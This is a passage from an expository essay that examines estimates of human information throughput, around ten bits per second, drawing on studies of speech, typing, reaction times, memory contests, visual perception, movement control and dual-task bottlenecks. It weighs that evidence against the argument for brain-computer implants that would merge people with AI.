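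Bergey and DeDeo also treat their figure as an average, since some seconds of speech convey far more than others. People may predict each other better than the model does, because they can see gestures and share knowledge they don't mention, so the figure may be too high. It may instead be too low if listeners' attention wanders and the model predicts better than they do.

Reading aloud from books seems to convey more information than conversation. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (Kamper, 2026) analysed 960 hours of English audiobooks containing about 9.4 million words. That is 163 words a minute, almost the same pace as Zheng and Meister's narrator, yet the estimated information rate was 28 bits per second using a small language model trained on the transcripts, and 25 using a much larger one, Qwen2.5-3B. Part of the reason is again missing context. The larger model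 was given only a sample of other text and the current utterance, without punctuation or the earlier pages that would have introduced the characters and the plot. The true rate is therefore lower than 25, but Kamper's results do not show how much lower, and a narrator's rate could still be well above 13.

| Activity | Source | Context available to the predictor | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
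| Copy-typing, 120 words a minute | Zheng and Meister | About 100 letters | 10 |
| Narration, 160 words a minute | Zheng and Meister | About 100 letters | 13 |
| Conversation | Bergey and DeDeo | The preceding 128 tokens | 13 |
| Reading audiobooks aloud | Kamper | A sample of other text and the utterance so far | 25 |
| Reading texts aloud in 17 languages | Coupé and colleagues | The preceding syllable in the same word | 39 |

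Moore (2025), in *What Needs to be Known*, assigns the two best-known figures to different levels of language, 39 bits per second to sounds and 13 to words. Kamper's analysis suggests a better explanation, which is that the estimates differ mainly because their predictors use different amounts of context and the people in the recordings were saying different things. With a perfect predictor, the choice of unit would make no difference, because anyone who knows the words of an utterance and how to pronounce them also knows the syllables. If "York" always followed "New", hearing it would add no information, whether one counted the two words separately or as a single name.

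All of these methods leave out tone of voice, which can turn "great" from praise into a complaint. An estimate based on transcripts could therefore be too low, although including tone probably wouldn't change the order of magnitude for most speakers.

### What speakers do with the time

Bergey and DeDeo also found that speakers spend more time on words that are harder to predict. Unpredictable words are longer, but the same word also takes longer to say in a surprising context. Speakers tend to pause before an unpredictable word or stretch out the word before it. An "um", "uh" or "like" is a stronger sign of an unpredictable word, and the word after it carries about 1.7 bits more than it otherwise would.

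Speakers hesitate before unexpected words even when the words are easy to say, so articulation is probably not the only limit on their speed. The hesitation suggests that choosing a word takes time, although speakers may also slow down to help the listener. Predictability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation that Bergey and DeDeo tried to explain, and some hesitation comes from other kinds of thinking. In their example, a teacher about to tell a student that a grade is an F may pause to check, even though everyone expects the F.

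### Lamps and targets

Language is a complicated test because nobody knows its entropy exactly, but in the laboratory an experimenter can set the probabilities. In 1952, the psychologist William Hick had people watch between two and ten lamps, which flashed in random order, and press the key that matched each flash. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each doubling of the choices added about the same delay. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment the following year, measured the choices in bits, and found that reaction time rose linearly with the number of bits. According to Zheng and Meister, people gained information at about five bits per second, and later experimental designs gave rates from a few bits per second to ten.

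Vertegaal, Tarun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Inference*, write Hick's law as

RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)

where RT is the reaction time and n is the number of alternatives. The usual reason for adding one is that the person must also decide whether any lamp has lit at all. The constant b is the time that each bit takes. A rate of five bits per second corresponds to a b of 0.2 seconds, so going from three lamps to seven, which adds one bit, would add 0.2 seconds to each response.

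The constant a is a delay that does not depend on the number of lamps. It includes the time signals take to travel from the eye and to the hand. An implant that bypassed the arm would shorten a. To speed up hard decisions, it would also have to shorten b, the part that grows with the number of choices.

The fixed delay also helps explain why this task gives a lower rate than typing. If a is 0.2 seconds, each response with seven lamps takes 0.8 seconds and conveys three bits. That is 3.75 bits per second, though b alone would allow five. A typist can keep much of this delay from slowing her down by reading the next word while still typing the last one, but Hick's participants could not prepare for a lamp before it lit.

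Paul Fitts tested movement itself. In experiments that he published in 1954, practised participants moved their forearms back and forth between small targets as quickly as they could. He treated a movement as a selection: a hand that lands in a narrow target has picked out one small region from all the places it could have reached. Vertegaal and colleagues give a modern version of the law:

MT = a + b log₂(A/W + 1)

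MT is the movement time, A is the distance to the target, and W is the target's width. If a target is 2 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres away, the difficulty is log₂ 16, or four bits. Making this movement every 0.4 seconds gives a rate of ten bits per second. In bursts of up to 20 seconds, Fitts's participants reached 10 to 12 bits per second in all four tasks. In 1964, Fitts and a colleague varied the demands for speed and accuracy, and the rate stayed at about ten bits per second.

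Fitts's rate is strikingly close to the typing rate, but his bits are not quite the same as a typist's. His participants knew where the targets were and moved between them in a fixed order, so an observer who knew the task could have predicted each target, just as an observer can predict key presses when lamps light from left to right. The observer could not have predicted whether the hand would land accurately. Fitts therefore measured how precisely people can control a movement at speed, rather than how fast they can choose between alternatives. The two abilities might share a limit, but the similarity between the rates is not enough to establish that.

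### Counting moves in games

Zheng and Meister also consider video games, in which players are under pressure and have long practice. They assume that a Tetris player chooses among at most 36 equally likely placements for each piece, and that the best players place three or four pieces a second. They report a rate of about seven bits per second, which seems to be a mistake. A choice among 36 equally likely placements carries 5.2 bits, so three or four choices a second would carry 16 to 21 bits per second. This corrected figure is an upper limit, because most placements would be bad moves and a good player's choice is often easy to predict.

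In the strategy game StarCraft, professionals reach 1,000 actions a minute during intense battles. Zheng and Meister assume one bit per action, which gives 16.7 bits per second, although they consider this generous because many key presses repeat the same order. They take the one-bit figure from English letters rather than measuring it in the game.

Several other entries in the survey, including narration and reading, rely on the same estimate of the information in English. Changing that estimate would move them all in the same direction, so they support one another less than independent measurements would. Hick's and Hyman's experiments are better evidence because the experimenters knew how many lamps there were. The contests in memorising cards and solving cubes are also better evidence, because the number of possible arrangements can be calculated exactly.

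### The comparison with the eye

Zheng and Meister's paper drew attention less for the figure of ten than for setting it beside the flow of information through the senses. They start with a cone, one of the light-sensitive cells that people use for everyday vision. Its voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts, and random noise accounts for about one millivolt, so it can signal roughly a hundred different levels. It can change about 20 times a second. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a standard formula for noisy channels, converts these numbers into a capacity:

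20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits/s

A human eye has about six million cones, which together could transmit 1.6 gigabits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to one gigabit per second and divide it by the typist's ten bits per second, which gives a ratio of a hundred million to one. They call this ratio the "sifting number" and think it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

The ratio compares a capacity with a task rate. The cones could transmit 1.6 gigabits per second if the light on each one varied quickly and independently of its neighbours, which doesn't happen in ordinary scenes. When a typist looks at a page, most neighbouring cones receive nearly the same light from the white paper, so an observer could predict much of one cone's signal from the next. Zheng and Meister arrive at the typist's ten bits per second by removing everything predictable or irrelevant to the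 task. They would have to assume that every key was equally likely, and count tiny differences in the timing and force of each stroke, to measure her fingers the way they measure her eyes.

The ratio also shrinks if the count starts further along the visual pathway. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Zheng and Meister estimate that, with strong stimulation, each fibre could fire 50 times a second and convey two bits per spike, or 100 megabits per second in total. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower figure of about ten megabits per second, based on recordings of guinea pig retinas, which carry about 875,000 bits per second, scaled up to the number of fibres in a human eye. Dividing this lower figure by ten bits per second would give a ratio of a million, a hundredth of the original.

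A million is still an enormous ratio, and it shows that the nervous system as a whole is not slow. Zheng and Meister calculate that even a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about ten bits per second, as much as the person does. But the typist needs only enough visual information to tell the text on the page from other plausible texts, which is about ten bits per second. The rest of what her eyes can transmit concerns the grain of the paper, the lighting and the objects on her desk, which she would have no reason to type even with a faster keyboard. The ratio therefore does not by itself show the great unused potential that an advocate of merging could see in it.

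Ten bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate of people's deliberate, task-relevant output. A careful typist's true rate might be six bits per second and an expressive narrator's 25, but the methods are too rough to detect such differences.

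## Memory contests, brief glimpses and the search for a faster stream of thought

According to the merger argument, people think much faster than their hands and mouths can express. If so, they should be much faster at tasks that don't use the hands or mouth. Blindfolded cube solving comes close to such a task because it separates taking in information from acting on it. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory, with a timer running throughout.

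A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so knowing which one it is in takes log₂(4.3 × 10¹⁹), or about 65 bits. Zheng and Meister analysed a record solve of 12.78 seconds, in which the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube:

65 bits / 5.5 s = 11.8 bits/s

Solving the cube took the other 7.3 seconds, a rate of 8.9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister argue that if muscles were a serious limit, competitors would need far less time to inspect the cube than to turn it. The fairly even split is good evidence against thought being much faster than movement in this task. However, the inspection phase includes memorising the cube, which might be slower than other kinds of thought.

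Zheng and Meister turned to memory contests to see whether storage makes a difference. In speed cards, contestants look through a shuffled deck as quickly as they can and later recall its order. They can't begin recall until five minutes after they first see the deck, so they must remember the cards for much longer than a cuber remembers a cube. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, and the record holder needed 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. In five-minute binary, contestants memorise as many random ones and zeros as they can. The record is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits per second.

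### Newer records

The cube record has fallen since then, but not by enough to change the estimated rate much. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to solve a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube blindfolded* lists a solve of 11.56 seconds by Tommy Cherry on 28 June 2026. Even if the whole improvement over 12.78 seconds came from faster looking, the rate would rise only to about 15 bits per second. An easy scramble may also have helped in a single record solve. Guinness World Records' *Fastest average time to solve a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube blindfolded* gives Cherry's best average as 13.97 seconds, and if he spent the same share of that time looking, he took in about 11 bits per second.

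The record stood at 5 minutes and 42 seconds in 2001, according to Guinness World Records' *Meet the puzzle cube master* (2026), so competitors are now thirty times faster. Human brains have presumably changed little since then, so the early records reflected poor technique more than any mental limit. Today's records could also be well short of the limit, but progress has slowed. Cherry's first record, in 2021, was 15.27 seconds, and the record has fallen by only a quarter in the five years since.

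The official record for five-minute binary has not changed since April 2019, according to the International Association of Memory's list, *5-minute Binary*. Other contests give higher rates. *An introduction to memory competitions, records and techniques* (Wiederhold, 2025) converts the records of several competitions into bits per second.

| Task | Bits memorised | Seconds of viewing | Bits per second |
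|---|---|---|---|
| 1,467 binary digits | 1,467 | 300 | 4.9 |
| Deck of cards, online record | 226 | 12.25 | 18.4 |
| 80 decimal digits, online record | 266 | 11.45 | 23.2 |
| 45 words out of 50, in training | 537 | 12.77 | 42.0 |
| 50 binary digits | 50 | 1 | 50.0 |
| 17 decimal digits, unofficial | 56 | 0.5 | 113 |

The results for digits are consistent across top competitors. According to *Ladder for Best Scores at Memory League Competitive Scene* (2025), the six best competitors of that year memorised 80 digits in 11.73 to 13.91 seconds, or 19 to 23 bits per second. Trained people can therefore take in information at two to four times Zheng and Meister's central figure in bursts of about ten seconds. These results give merger advocates no evidence of thought at a thousand bits per second.

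Wiederhold found that the rate falls steadily as the task gets longer. If T is the viewing time in seconds, the records roughly follow

R(T) ≈ 47.8 × T^(−0.36) bits/s

This gives about 21 bits per second for ten seconds of viewing, 6 for five minutes and 2.5 for an hour. Wiederhold thinks the rate falls mainly because of forgetting, since competitors in long events have to review what they have memorized and form more vivid associations. Someone working with a machine that remembered everything would have less need to do this, so we may learn little from the decline about a merged person's stamina. But the rate in contests depends on how long they last, so a figure of ten bits per second partly reflects the length of the events chosen.

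There seem to be no people with photographic memories. Zheng and Meister discuss a 1970 report of a person who seemed to memorise a pattern of 10,000 random dots in two minutes, a rate of about 83 bits per second. They know of no later study that supports the report, and they point out that anyone with this ability would easily win memory contests.

### What the timer leaves out

Competitors in speed cards stop the timer when they finish looking at the deck, but Wiederhold notes that they immediately start going over it in their heads. If the record holder spent another 12.74 seconds on this, his rate would halve to 8.9 bits per second. Going over the deck cannot add cards he failed to take in the first time. The original figure of 17.7 bits per second is therefore still a fair estimate of how fast he took in the order, though too high for how fast he could memorise it.

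The problem is worse for very short displays. Joaquín Garcia memorised 50 binary digits shown for one second, but only 100 when he had four seconds. He therefore gained only about 17 bits per second from the three extra seconds. He may have still been working through the digits after the one-second display ended, or the later digits may have been harder to retain. Either way, he could not sustain 50 bits per second for even four seconds.

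Wiederhold draws almost the opposite conclusion, that the contests understate how fast memory works. Competitors spend months learning a fixed image for every group of two or three digits. To memorise a number, they place its images along an imagined walk, known as a memory palace. In one system, the digits 023682 become a snowman slam-dunking a flag. Andrea Muzii, who has memorised 80 digits in 9.75 seconds in training, estimated that he needs about 8.25 seconds just to turn them into images. If he did that first and memorised the images afterwards, the memorising would take only 1.5 seconds, a rate of 177 bits per second. Similar calculations for two other competitors gave 78 and 141 bits per second.

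These are the highest rates anyone has derived from the contests for a purely mental process, but they are very sensitive to Muzii's estimate of his reading time. If that time were 10% longer than he thinks, the rate would be nearly 400 bits per second, and if it were 10% shorter, about 115. Wiederhold accepts that reading and memorising may overlap, in which case subtracting the reading time is invalid. Even if they do not overlap, reading involves more than taking in digits, because Muzii has to use his memory to recognise 647 as a particular image. He would still have to do this if an implant delivered the digits straight to his brain.

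### Two objects in half a second

The highest range in Zheng and Meister's survey, 30 to 50 bits per second, comes from an experiment prompted by television research. In *Some studies in the speed of visual perception*, Sziklai (1956) measured the detail in broadcast pictures and found surprisingly little, less than 5% on a normalised scale. He suspected that viewers' preferences had influenced what broadcasters showed, so he tested how fast people could perceive things.

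As Zheng and Meister describe the experiment, he showed 50 people a set of 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one object, most recognised two, and one person managed three. Sziklai assumed that people choose each name from about a thousand nouns for things that can be drawn. A choice among a thousand equally likely nouns carries about 10 bits, so two names carry 20:

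20 bits / 0.5 s = 40 bits/s

This calculation probably counts too many bits. Someone who says "dog" reveals that one of the 16 drawings showed a dog, but even an observer who knew all 16 could not have predicted that the person would pick the dog. The mutual information formula subtracts this remaining uncertainty from the total. If all 16 drawings were equally likely to be picked, each name would convey log₂(1,000/16), or about 6 bits, and the rate would fall to 24 bits per second.

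Dividing by half a second is harder to defend. The drawings disappeared after that time, but participants could keep identifying what they had seen. If they needed two seconds to recognise and name both objects, they processed the original 20 bits at 10 bits per second.

Dividing the information in a person's answer by the display time can overstate how fast they process it, especially when the display is short. *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996) describes an experiment in which people decided whether a photograph, flashed for only 20 milliseconds, contained an animal. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so dividing by the display time gives at most 50 bits per second. But scalp recordings of brain activity showed that responses to pictures with and without animals began to differ only after about 150 milliseconds. Dividing by that time gives less than 7 bits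 per second, and the participants took even longer to respond.

In experiments published in 1960, the psychologist George Sperling flashed groups of consonants for different lengths of time and asked people to write down as many as they could. They usually managed four or five, whether the letters appeared for 15 milliseconds or 500. A choice among about twenty consonants carries 4.3 bits, so four and a half letters carry about 19 bits. Dividing by the longest display time gives 39 bits per second, almost the same as Sziklai's result. Dividing by the shortest gives about 1,300, and the same performance cannot be evidence for both speeds.

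It may therefore be better to describe a single glimpse by the number of bits a person takes in than by a rate. *The information capacity of visual attention* proposes that attention can handle a fixed number of bits from a display. In its experiments, people looked for a stationary dot among moving ones and performed perfectly until the number of dots passed a critical point. Converting such a limit into bits per second would also require knowing how soon a person is ready for the next display.

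### Seeing more than one can report

Sperling's participants often said they had seen more letters than they could write down, because the others faded while they were writing. Experiences like this make the merger argument appealing. To test the participants' claim, Sperling arranged the letters in rows, for example three rows of four, and flashed them for 50 milliseconds. Just after they disappeared, a high, medium or low tone indicated which row to report.

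People could then report about three of the four letters in the chosen row. They did not know in advance which row it would be, so they must have had about three letters available from every row, or nine in all. That is about 39 bits, twice what they could report when asked for everything. But when Sperling delayed the tone by a second, people did little better than if he had asked for the whole display.

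Sperling's result is solid evidence that the brain briefly holds more than a person can report. A device with good enough access to the visual system might recover all nine letters before they faded, but a camera pointed at the screen could capture all twelve. The tone let people choose which letters to report, but it did not help them report more in total. They still produced about three.

The philosopher Ned Block has used these experiments to argue that experience is richer than thought or speech. In his terms, phenomenal consciousness (what an experience is like for the person having it) "overflows" access consciousness (information available for reasoning, reporting and deciding what to do). On his view, the participants experienced all or nearly all the letters in detail, but only a few letters became available for them to use.

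Block's view is the best philosophical support for the idea of a richer inner life, but it helps the merger argument less than it appears to. If Block is right, the extra content is by definition unavailable to the person for reasoning or decisions at the time. An implant might pick it up, which would make it decodable information, but the person would not be choosing to send it. A machine might learn something valuable this way, such as how much a pain hurts or which part of a scene looks threatening, but it would not receive instructions any faster.

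Others deny that the experience is as rich as it seems. Zheng and Meister call this richness an illusion, known as subjective inflation. People feel that they see the whole scene in sharp colour, but their resolution drops steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze. They rarely notice because they find detail wherever they look. Readers can check this by staring at one letter on a page and trying to identify the letters on either side without moving their eyes. Zheng and Meister also suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table.

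Inattentional blindness is a more striking example. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a video and counted the passes between basketball players. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. The gorilla was large, in plain view and on screen for several seconds, so poor peripheral vision does not explain why they missed it.

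These findings show that the impression of seeing a scene in rich detail is poor evidence of how much someone has taken in. They do not refute Block, who can reply that the viewers saw the gorilla but did not register it well enough to report it. Inflation also cannot account for Sperling's nine letters, because people who only imagined seeing them could not have named them when the tone sounded. The disagreement is about whether people consciously experienced the letters before the tone directed their attention to them. An engineer does not need to settle it, since the signal was in the brain either way. However, if much of the apparent detail is inflation, an implant that recorded everything in the visual system would record less than its owner expected.

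### The speed of inner speech

The merger argument is mainly about what people would like to send out, rather than what they take in through vision. The most direct evidence that they have a great deal to send is a 1990 estimate by Rodney Korba. He asked people to solve short verbal problems silently, then report the words that had gone through their minds, which were usually few and fragmentary. He also asked them to set out in full sentences the reasoning that the fragments stood for. He then divided the length of the full version by the time they had taken to solve the problem, and got a rate equivalent to more than 4,000 words a minute.

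That is about 25 times as fast as a narrator speaks. At five bits a word, it would be more than 330 bits per second, about three times the highest rate in the contests.

Even so, Korba based his figure of 4,000 words a minute on the words people composed afterwards, at leisure, to explain their thoughts, not on words he observed going through their minds. They might have worked out some of the explanation only while giving it. Their memory of the original fragments could also have been wrong, and nobody could check it.

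Converting the words of an explanation into bits can also overstate how much information the person processed. Suppose a person solves a puzzle in two seconds and then needs 130 words to explain how. At ten bits per second, two seconds are enough to select one line of reasoning from about a million. If the person already knows how such puzzles work, that selection may be all that happened in those two seconds, and most of the 130 words follow from it. Similarly, in the memory contests, Muzii's rivals who use that system turn each six-digit number into one of exactly a million scenes, such as a snowman slam-dunking a flag. The scene seems much richer than the number but carries the same 20 bits.

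Korba's result is still encouraging for implant designers. If people think in fragments that take many words to spell out, a device that could pick up the fragments might save them a lot of talking, and an AI system with detailed information about them could fill in the rest. Researchers have begun to decode inner speech with implants. People could send shorter messages without having to make decisions any faster, but the saving would depend on how well the system interpreted those messages.

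### The Musk illusion

Zheng and Meister extend the idea of subjective inflation from seeing to thinking. At ten bits per second, a person can choose any one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible thoughts or actions in the next second. They suggest that because every one of these is available, people feel as if they could have them all at once, though in practice they have them one after another. They call this the Musk illusion.

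On this account, a faster connection would not let people send a store of finished thoughts, because they have not formed most of those thoughts yet. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about ten bits per second, and say he "could just use a telephone".

Their account explains how the impression of a rich inner life could arise if the ceiling is real. It is not independent evidence for the ceiling, and nobody has shown that people who have this impression are making the particular mistake that Zheng and Meister describe. The impression might also have a better basis. Before someone speaks, the brain may prepare several options in parallel and favour some over others, and their words show none of this. A device that detected these leanings could reveal that a user who said "yes" had nearly said "no". This information would be useful and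 could exceed ten bits per second. But it would concern a decision the person was still making, and the machine would have to wait for them to finish.

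## Movement control and double tasks

The estimate of ten bits per second covers things people do on purpose, such as typing, speaking and memorising cards, and leaves out what their bodies do without conscious control. While a typist copies a page, her back muscles keep her upright, her eyes jump from word to word, and her fingers correct their aim before she notices that it was off.

The main published objection to the estimate is about this omission. In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, a 2025 Comment in Nature Neuroscience, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski hold that movement control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information throughput.

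Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, had already made the point to The New York Times (2024). He said the survey had left out the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But for conscious tasks and memories, he called the argument for a low rate "pretty airtight". People tell machines things deliberately, so the survey's best-known critic accepts the low rate for the kind of communication the merger argument is about.

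Zheng and Meister would agree with much of the objection. They distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, from a slow "inner brain", which combines a few selected bits with goals and memories to decide what to do. But they also write that human behaviour has a speed limit of ten bits per second "including motor function", and their evidence does not support that limit for all movement.

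Their formula would count many unconscious corrections. If a passenger's task is to stay standing on a lurching bus, every correction that prevents a fall affects the outcome, so the mutual information between the lurches and the corrections is part of her throughput, whether or not she notices making them. The survey omits these bits because it covers hardly any such tasks.

The claim about neurons is plausible. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, although parts of it also contribute to thinking. But the number of neurons is no better a measure of throughput than the number of electrodes in an implant.

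### The bits in a posture

It is harder to say how much higher the rate would be. Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, offers a calculation that gives about 465 bits per second. Angle, who runs Paradromics, takes 14 joints (the shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees, ankles, spine and neck), allows each one ten possible positions, and records them all ten times a second:

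14 joints × log₂ 10 bits × 10 per second ≈ 465 bits/s

Angle uses this figure to argue that the body could express far more than the mind decides, which counts against the idea that bodies hold minds back. He suggests trying to write a different sentence with each hand while speaking. Hardly anyone can think of the words for all three at once, although the hands and mouth can make the movements.

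The figure is a reasonable rough indication of what the body could do. It is the number of bits needed to describe someone's posture to an observer who knows nothing about how people move, which is not the same as throughput. The calculation treats all 10¹⁴ combinations of positions as equally likely, whatever the person was doing a tenth of a second earlier.

Real joints are much more predictable. An elbow cannot go from straight to fully bent in a tenth of a second. If each joint could only stay where it was or move one position either way, with equal odds, it would carry log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the total would fall to 222 bits per second. If the joints also stayed still four-fifths of the time, it would fall to 129. Joints also move together, as the hip, knee and ankle do when a person takes a step. If the 14 joints moved as though only four of them were independent, the total would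 then be 37 bits per second. These assumptions are only illustrative, but together they reduce the estimate for the same person by more than nine-tenths.

Measuring movement more finely raises the figure. Angle notes that the body has more than 200 degrees of freedom, or separate ways of moving, and that people can control many joints to within a degree, though he allows that the body's mechanics rule out many combinations. With 180 positions for each of 200 degrees of freedom, the same calculation gives about 15,000 bits per second. But this doesn't show that a person controls that much information, because the movements of a mannequin falling downstairs could take just as many bits to describe.

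### Measuring movement fairly

A fair measurement has to separate the movement that a person controls from the movement that just happens. Fitts had a principle for this, which *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) quotes. He held that the information capacity of a movement is "limited only by the amount of statistical variability, or noise", that appears when people try to repeat it. An experimenter can therefore ask for the same movement many times, and treat what recurs as signal and what varies as noise. A standard formula for noisy channels then gives the bits in each independent measurement:

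½ log₂(1 + S/N)

S is the variance of the intended movement and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose an elbow's intended angle has a standard deviation of 20 degrees over a sequence of movements, and the person's errors have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Then S/N is 16, and each measurement carries about 2 bits instead of Angle's 3.3.

In *Information Capacity of Full-Body Movements*, Oulasvirta, Roos and colleagues (2013) extended the idea to the whole body. They measured the mutual information between repeated performances of the same sequence. They removed the overlap between body parts that move together, such as the wrist and the elbow, and aligned the recordings in time so that a slightly slower repetition didn't count as a different movement.

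This corrects the main faults in the posture calculation, but the resulting score, like Fitts's rates for the forearm, measures control rather than choice. A dancer who repeats a complicated routine exactly gets a high score because the first performance predicts the second so well. For the same reason, someone who has already watched the routine learns almost nothing from seeing it again.

Balance requires a different experiment because people don't plan the disturbances they correct for. A researcher could jolt people unpredictably and calculate the mutual information between the jolts and the corrections. Zheng and Meister did a similar calculation using published recordings of a tethered fly that turned in response to its rotating surroundings. The force of its turns conveyed 0.62 bits per second about the rotation, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in a fly's visual system conveys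 about this kind of stimulus. Zheng and Meister add that a fly in free flight, which has to steer in several dimensions, may convey more.

The result for the fly suggests that automatic control can also look slow if researchers measure one movement at a time. But a human body makes many corrections at once. A person who independently corrected a hundred muscles at one bit per second each would reach a hundred bits per second, ten times the ceiling. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are therefore probably right that the total for all movement exceeds ten bits per second. How much higher it is depends largely on how independent the corrections are.

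The content of these extra bits matters for the merger argument. Angle imagines a fairground game in which a player shoots a basketball at the left hoop if a screen shows a cat, and at the right hoop if it shows a dog. Choosing the hoop takes one bit of information. The throw takes far more, because the player has to judge the distance, feel the ball and adjust his arm as it moves. Jiang similarly describes a Rubik's cube solver who makes only a few choices a second about what to turn next, and relies on practised movements, touch and the cube's own mechanism to carry out the turns.

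Angle values this extra activity as part of the experience of playing, which is one of his reasons for building high-bandwidth implants. The activity is less useful to someone who wants to keep up with AI. Most of it concerns the weight of a ball and the stiffness of a particular arm, and a robot with its own balance and touch sensors would need different information. Data showing that the player's wrist had moved two degrees would give an AI system almost no further information about what the player wanted.

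The objection helps advocates in one respect. Large parts of the nervous system work quickly, in parallel and without supervision, and a device could conceivably connect a person to a machine through them, but this would not make the person's deliberate choices faster.

### Why a second decision has to wait

A ceiling of ten bits per second would matter much less if people could make many deliberate decisions at once. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at ten bits per second, which would total 10,000 bits per second. Experiments in which people do two tasks at once suggest that nothing like this happens.

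In a typical experiment, a person hears a high or low tone and presses one of two keys with the left hand to identify it. Shortly afterward, the letter A or B appears on a screen, and the person identifies it by pressing a key with the right hand. The experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the letter, and asks the person to give the tone priority. People typically respond more slowly to the later signal as the gap gets shorter (Strobach, 2024, *Practice effects on dual-task order coordination and its sequential adjustment*). Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

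*Individual differences effects on the psychological refractory period* tested 20 people over several training sessions. After training, when two signals were a second apart, people responded to the later one in 372 milliseconds on average. When the gap was only 15 milliseconds, they took 588 milliseconds, so the overlap delayed them by 216 milliseconds. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* notes that even pressing a button in response to a signal can delay another response by half a second or more. A driver at 30 miles an hour who braked half a second later would travel about seven metres further.

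The usual explanation divides each task into three stages: perceiving the signal, choosing the response and making the movement. According to *Better dual-task processing in simultaneous interpreters*, perceiving and moving can go on in parallel with anything else, but people can match only one signal to its response at a time. This stage is the serial bottleneck. The delay in responding to the letter is then

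delay = P(tone) + C(tone) − gap − P(letter)

where P is the time it takes to perceive a signal and C is the time it takes to choose the response. If the result is negative, there is no delay.

Suppose that perceiving a tone or a letter takes 100 milliseconds, choosing a response takes 200 and moving takes 75. A person who sees only the letter responds in 375 milliseconds. If the letter appears 15 milliseconds after a tone begins, the person recognises the letter 115 milliseconds after the tone began but is busy choosing a response to the tone until 300. Choosing a response to the letter is therefore delayed by 185 milliseconds, and the response comes 560 milliseconds after the letter appeared, close to the measured 588.

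This model predicts that when the gap is short, making the letter so faint that it takes 50 milliseconds longer to recognise will not delay the response, because the person would otherwise have been waiting during those 50 milliseconds. Making the choice itself harder, however, will delay the response. Harold Pashler and other psychologists found roughly this pattern in the 1980s, and it is still among the best evidence for a bottleneck at the choosing stage.

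The bottleneck limits how many decisions people can make in a second, but it does not by itself set a limit in bits. At 200 milliseconds per choice, a person could make five choices a second. Five choices between two keys carry 5 bits, whereas five choices from a thousand equally likely words would carry about 50, if choosing a word took no longer. But Hick's experiments with lamps showed that people take longer to choose when they have more alternatives. The ceiling therefore seems to depend both on the time each bit takes and on people's inability to work on several decisions at once.

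Listening seems to have a similar limit, even when it requires no response. At a noisy party, people can follow only one conversation, though their ears pick up all of them. Zheng and Meister point out that hearing a hundred pieces of gossip would be more useful than hearing one, yet the brain singles out one speaker before it divides the sound into words.

In 1953, the psychologist Colin Cherry played people a different message in each ear and asked them to repeat one of them aloud. They could say very little about the other message. Most failed to notice when it switched to another language, although they did notice when a woman's voice replaced a man's. In a 1959 experiment by Neville Moray, about a third of the listeners noticed their own name in the message they were ignoring, but noticing a name is much easier than following a second conversation.

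Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, according to Zheng and Meister. Analysing several at once would give players a powerful advantage, especially with the clock running.

### Whether practice removes the delay

With enough practice, people can sometimes do two simple tasks together as fast as they do each alone. *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* lists several possible reasons. A task may become automatic, it may bypass the bottleneck, or people may choose their responses faster. It also reports that people who had prepared with two tasks performed worse when they took on three.

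People differ widely in how much delay remains after practice. *Individual differences effects on the psychological refractory period* divided its 20 participants into two equal groups, with average delays of 92.5 and 337.9 milliseconds. Their response times on the practised task were much closer, at 288 and 322 milliseconds, so slow responses in general do not explain the longer delays.

Some psychologists think the bottleneck is a fixed part of the brain's structure. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* calls it "virtually immutable". Experiments that find no measurable delay may still be consistent with this view. Suppose a practised person recognises a tone in 50 milliseconds and chooses a response in another 50. If a letter appears at the same moment as the tone and takes 100 milliseconds to recognise, the person finishes choosing a response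 to the tone just as they are ready to choose one for the letter. Neither response is delayed, even though the person makes only one choice at a time. *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* notes that practice mostly improves performance on the auditory task, which fits this explanation.

*Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* describes another theory, the capacity-sharing model, in which people work on both choices at once but divide a limited capacity between them. If two 200-millisecond choices start together and each proceeds at half speed, both finish after 400 milliseconds. If one waits for the other, they finish after 200 and 400 milliseconds. The response to the later signal comes at the same time in either case, so researchers can distinguish the two theories by timing the response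 to the earlier signal, which sharing should slow down.

Among the 20 trained participants, a short gap did not slow the earlier response. This favours a queue, but defenders of capacity sharing can reply that people gave nearly all their capacity to the earlier task because they were instructed to. The dispute matters little to the merger argument, because people need 400 milliseconds for the two choices either way.

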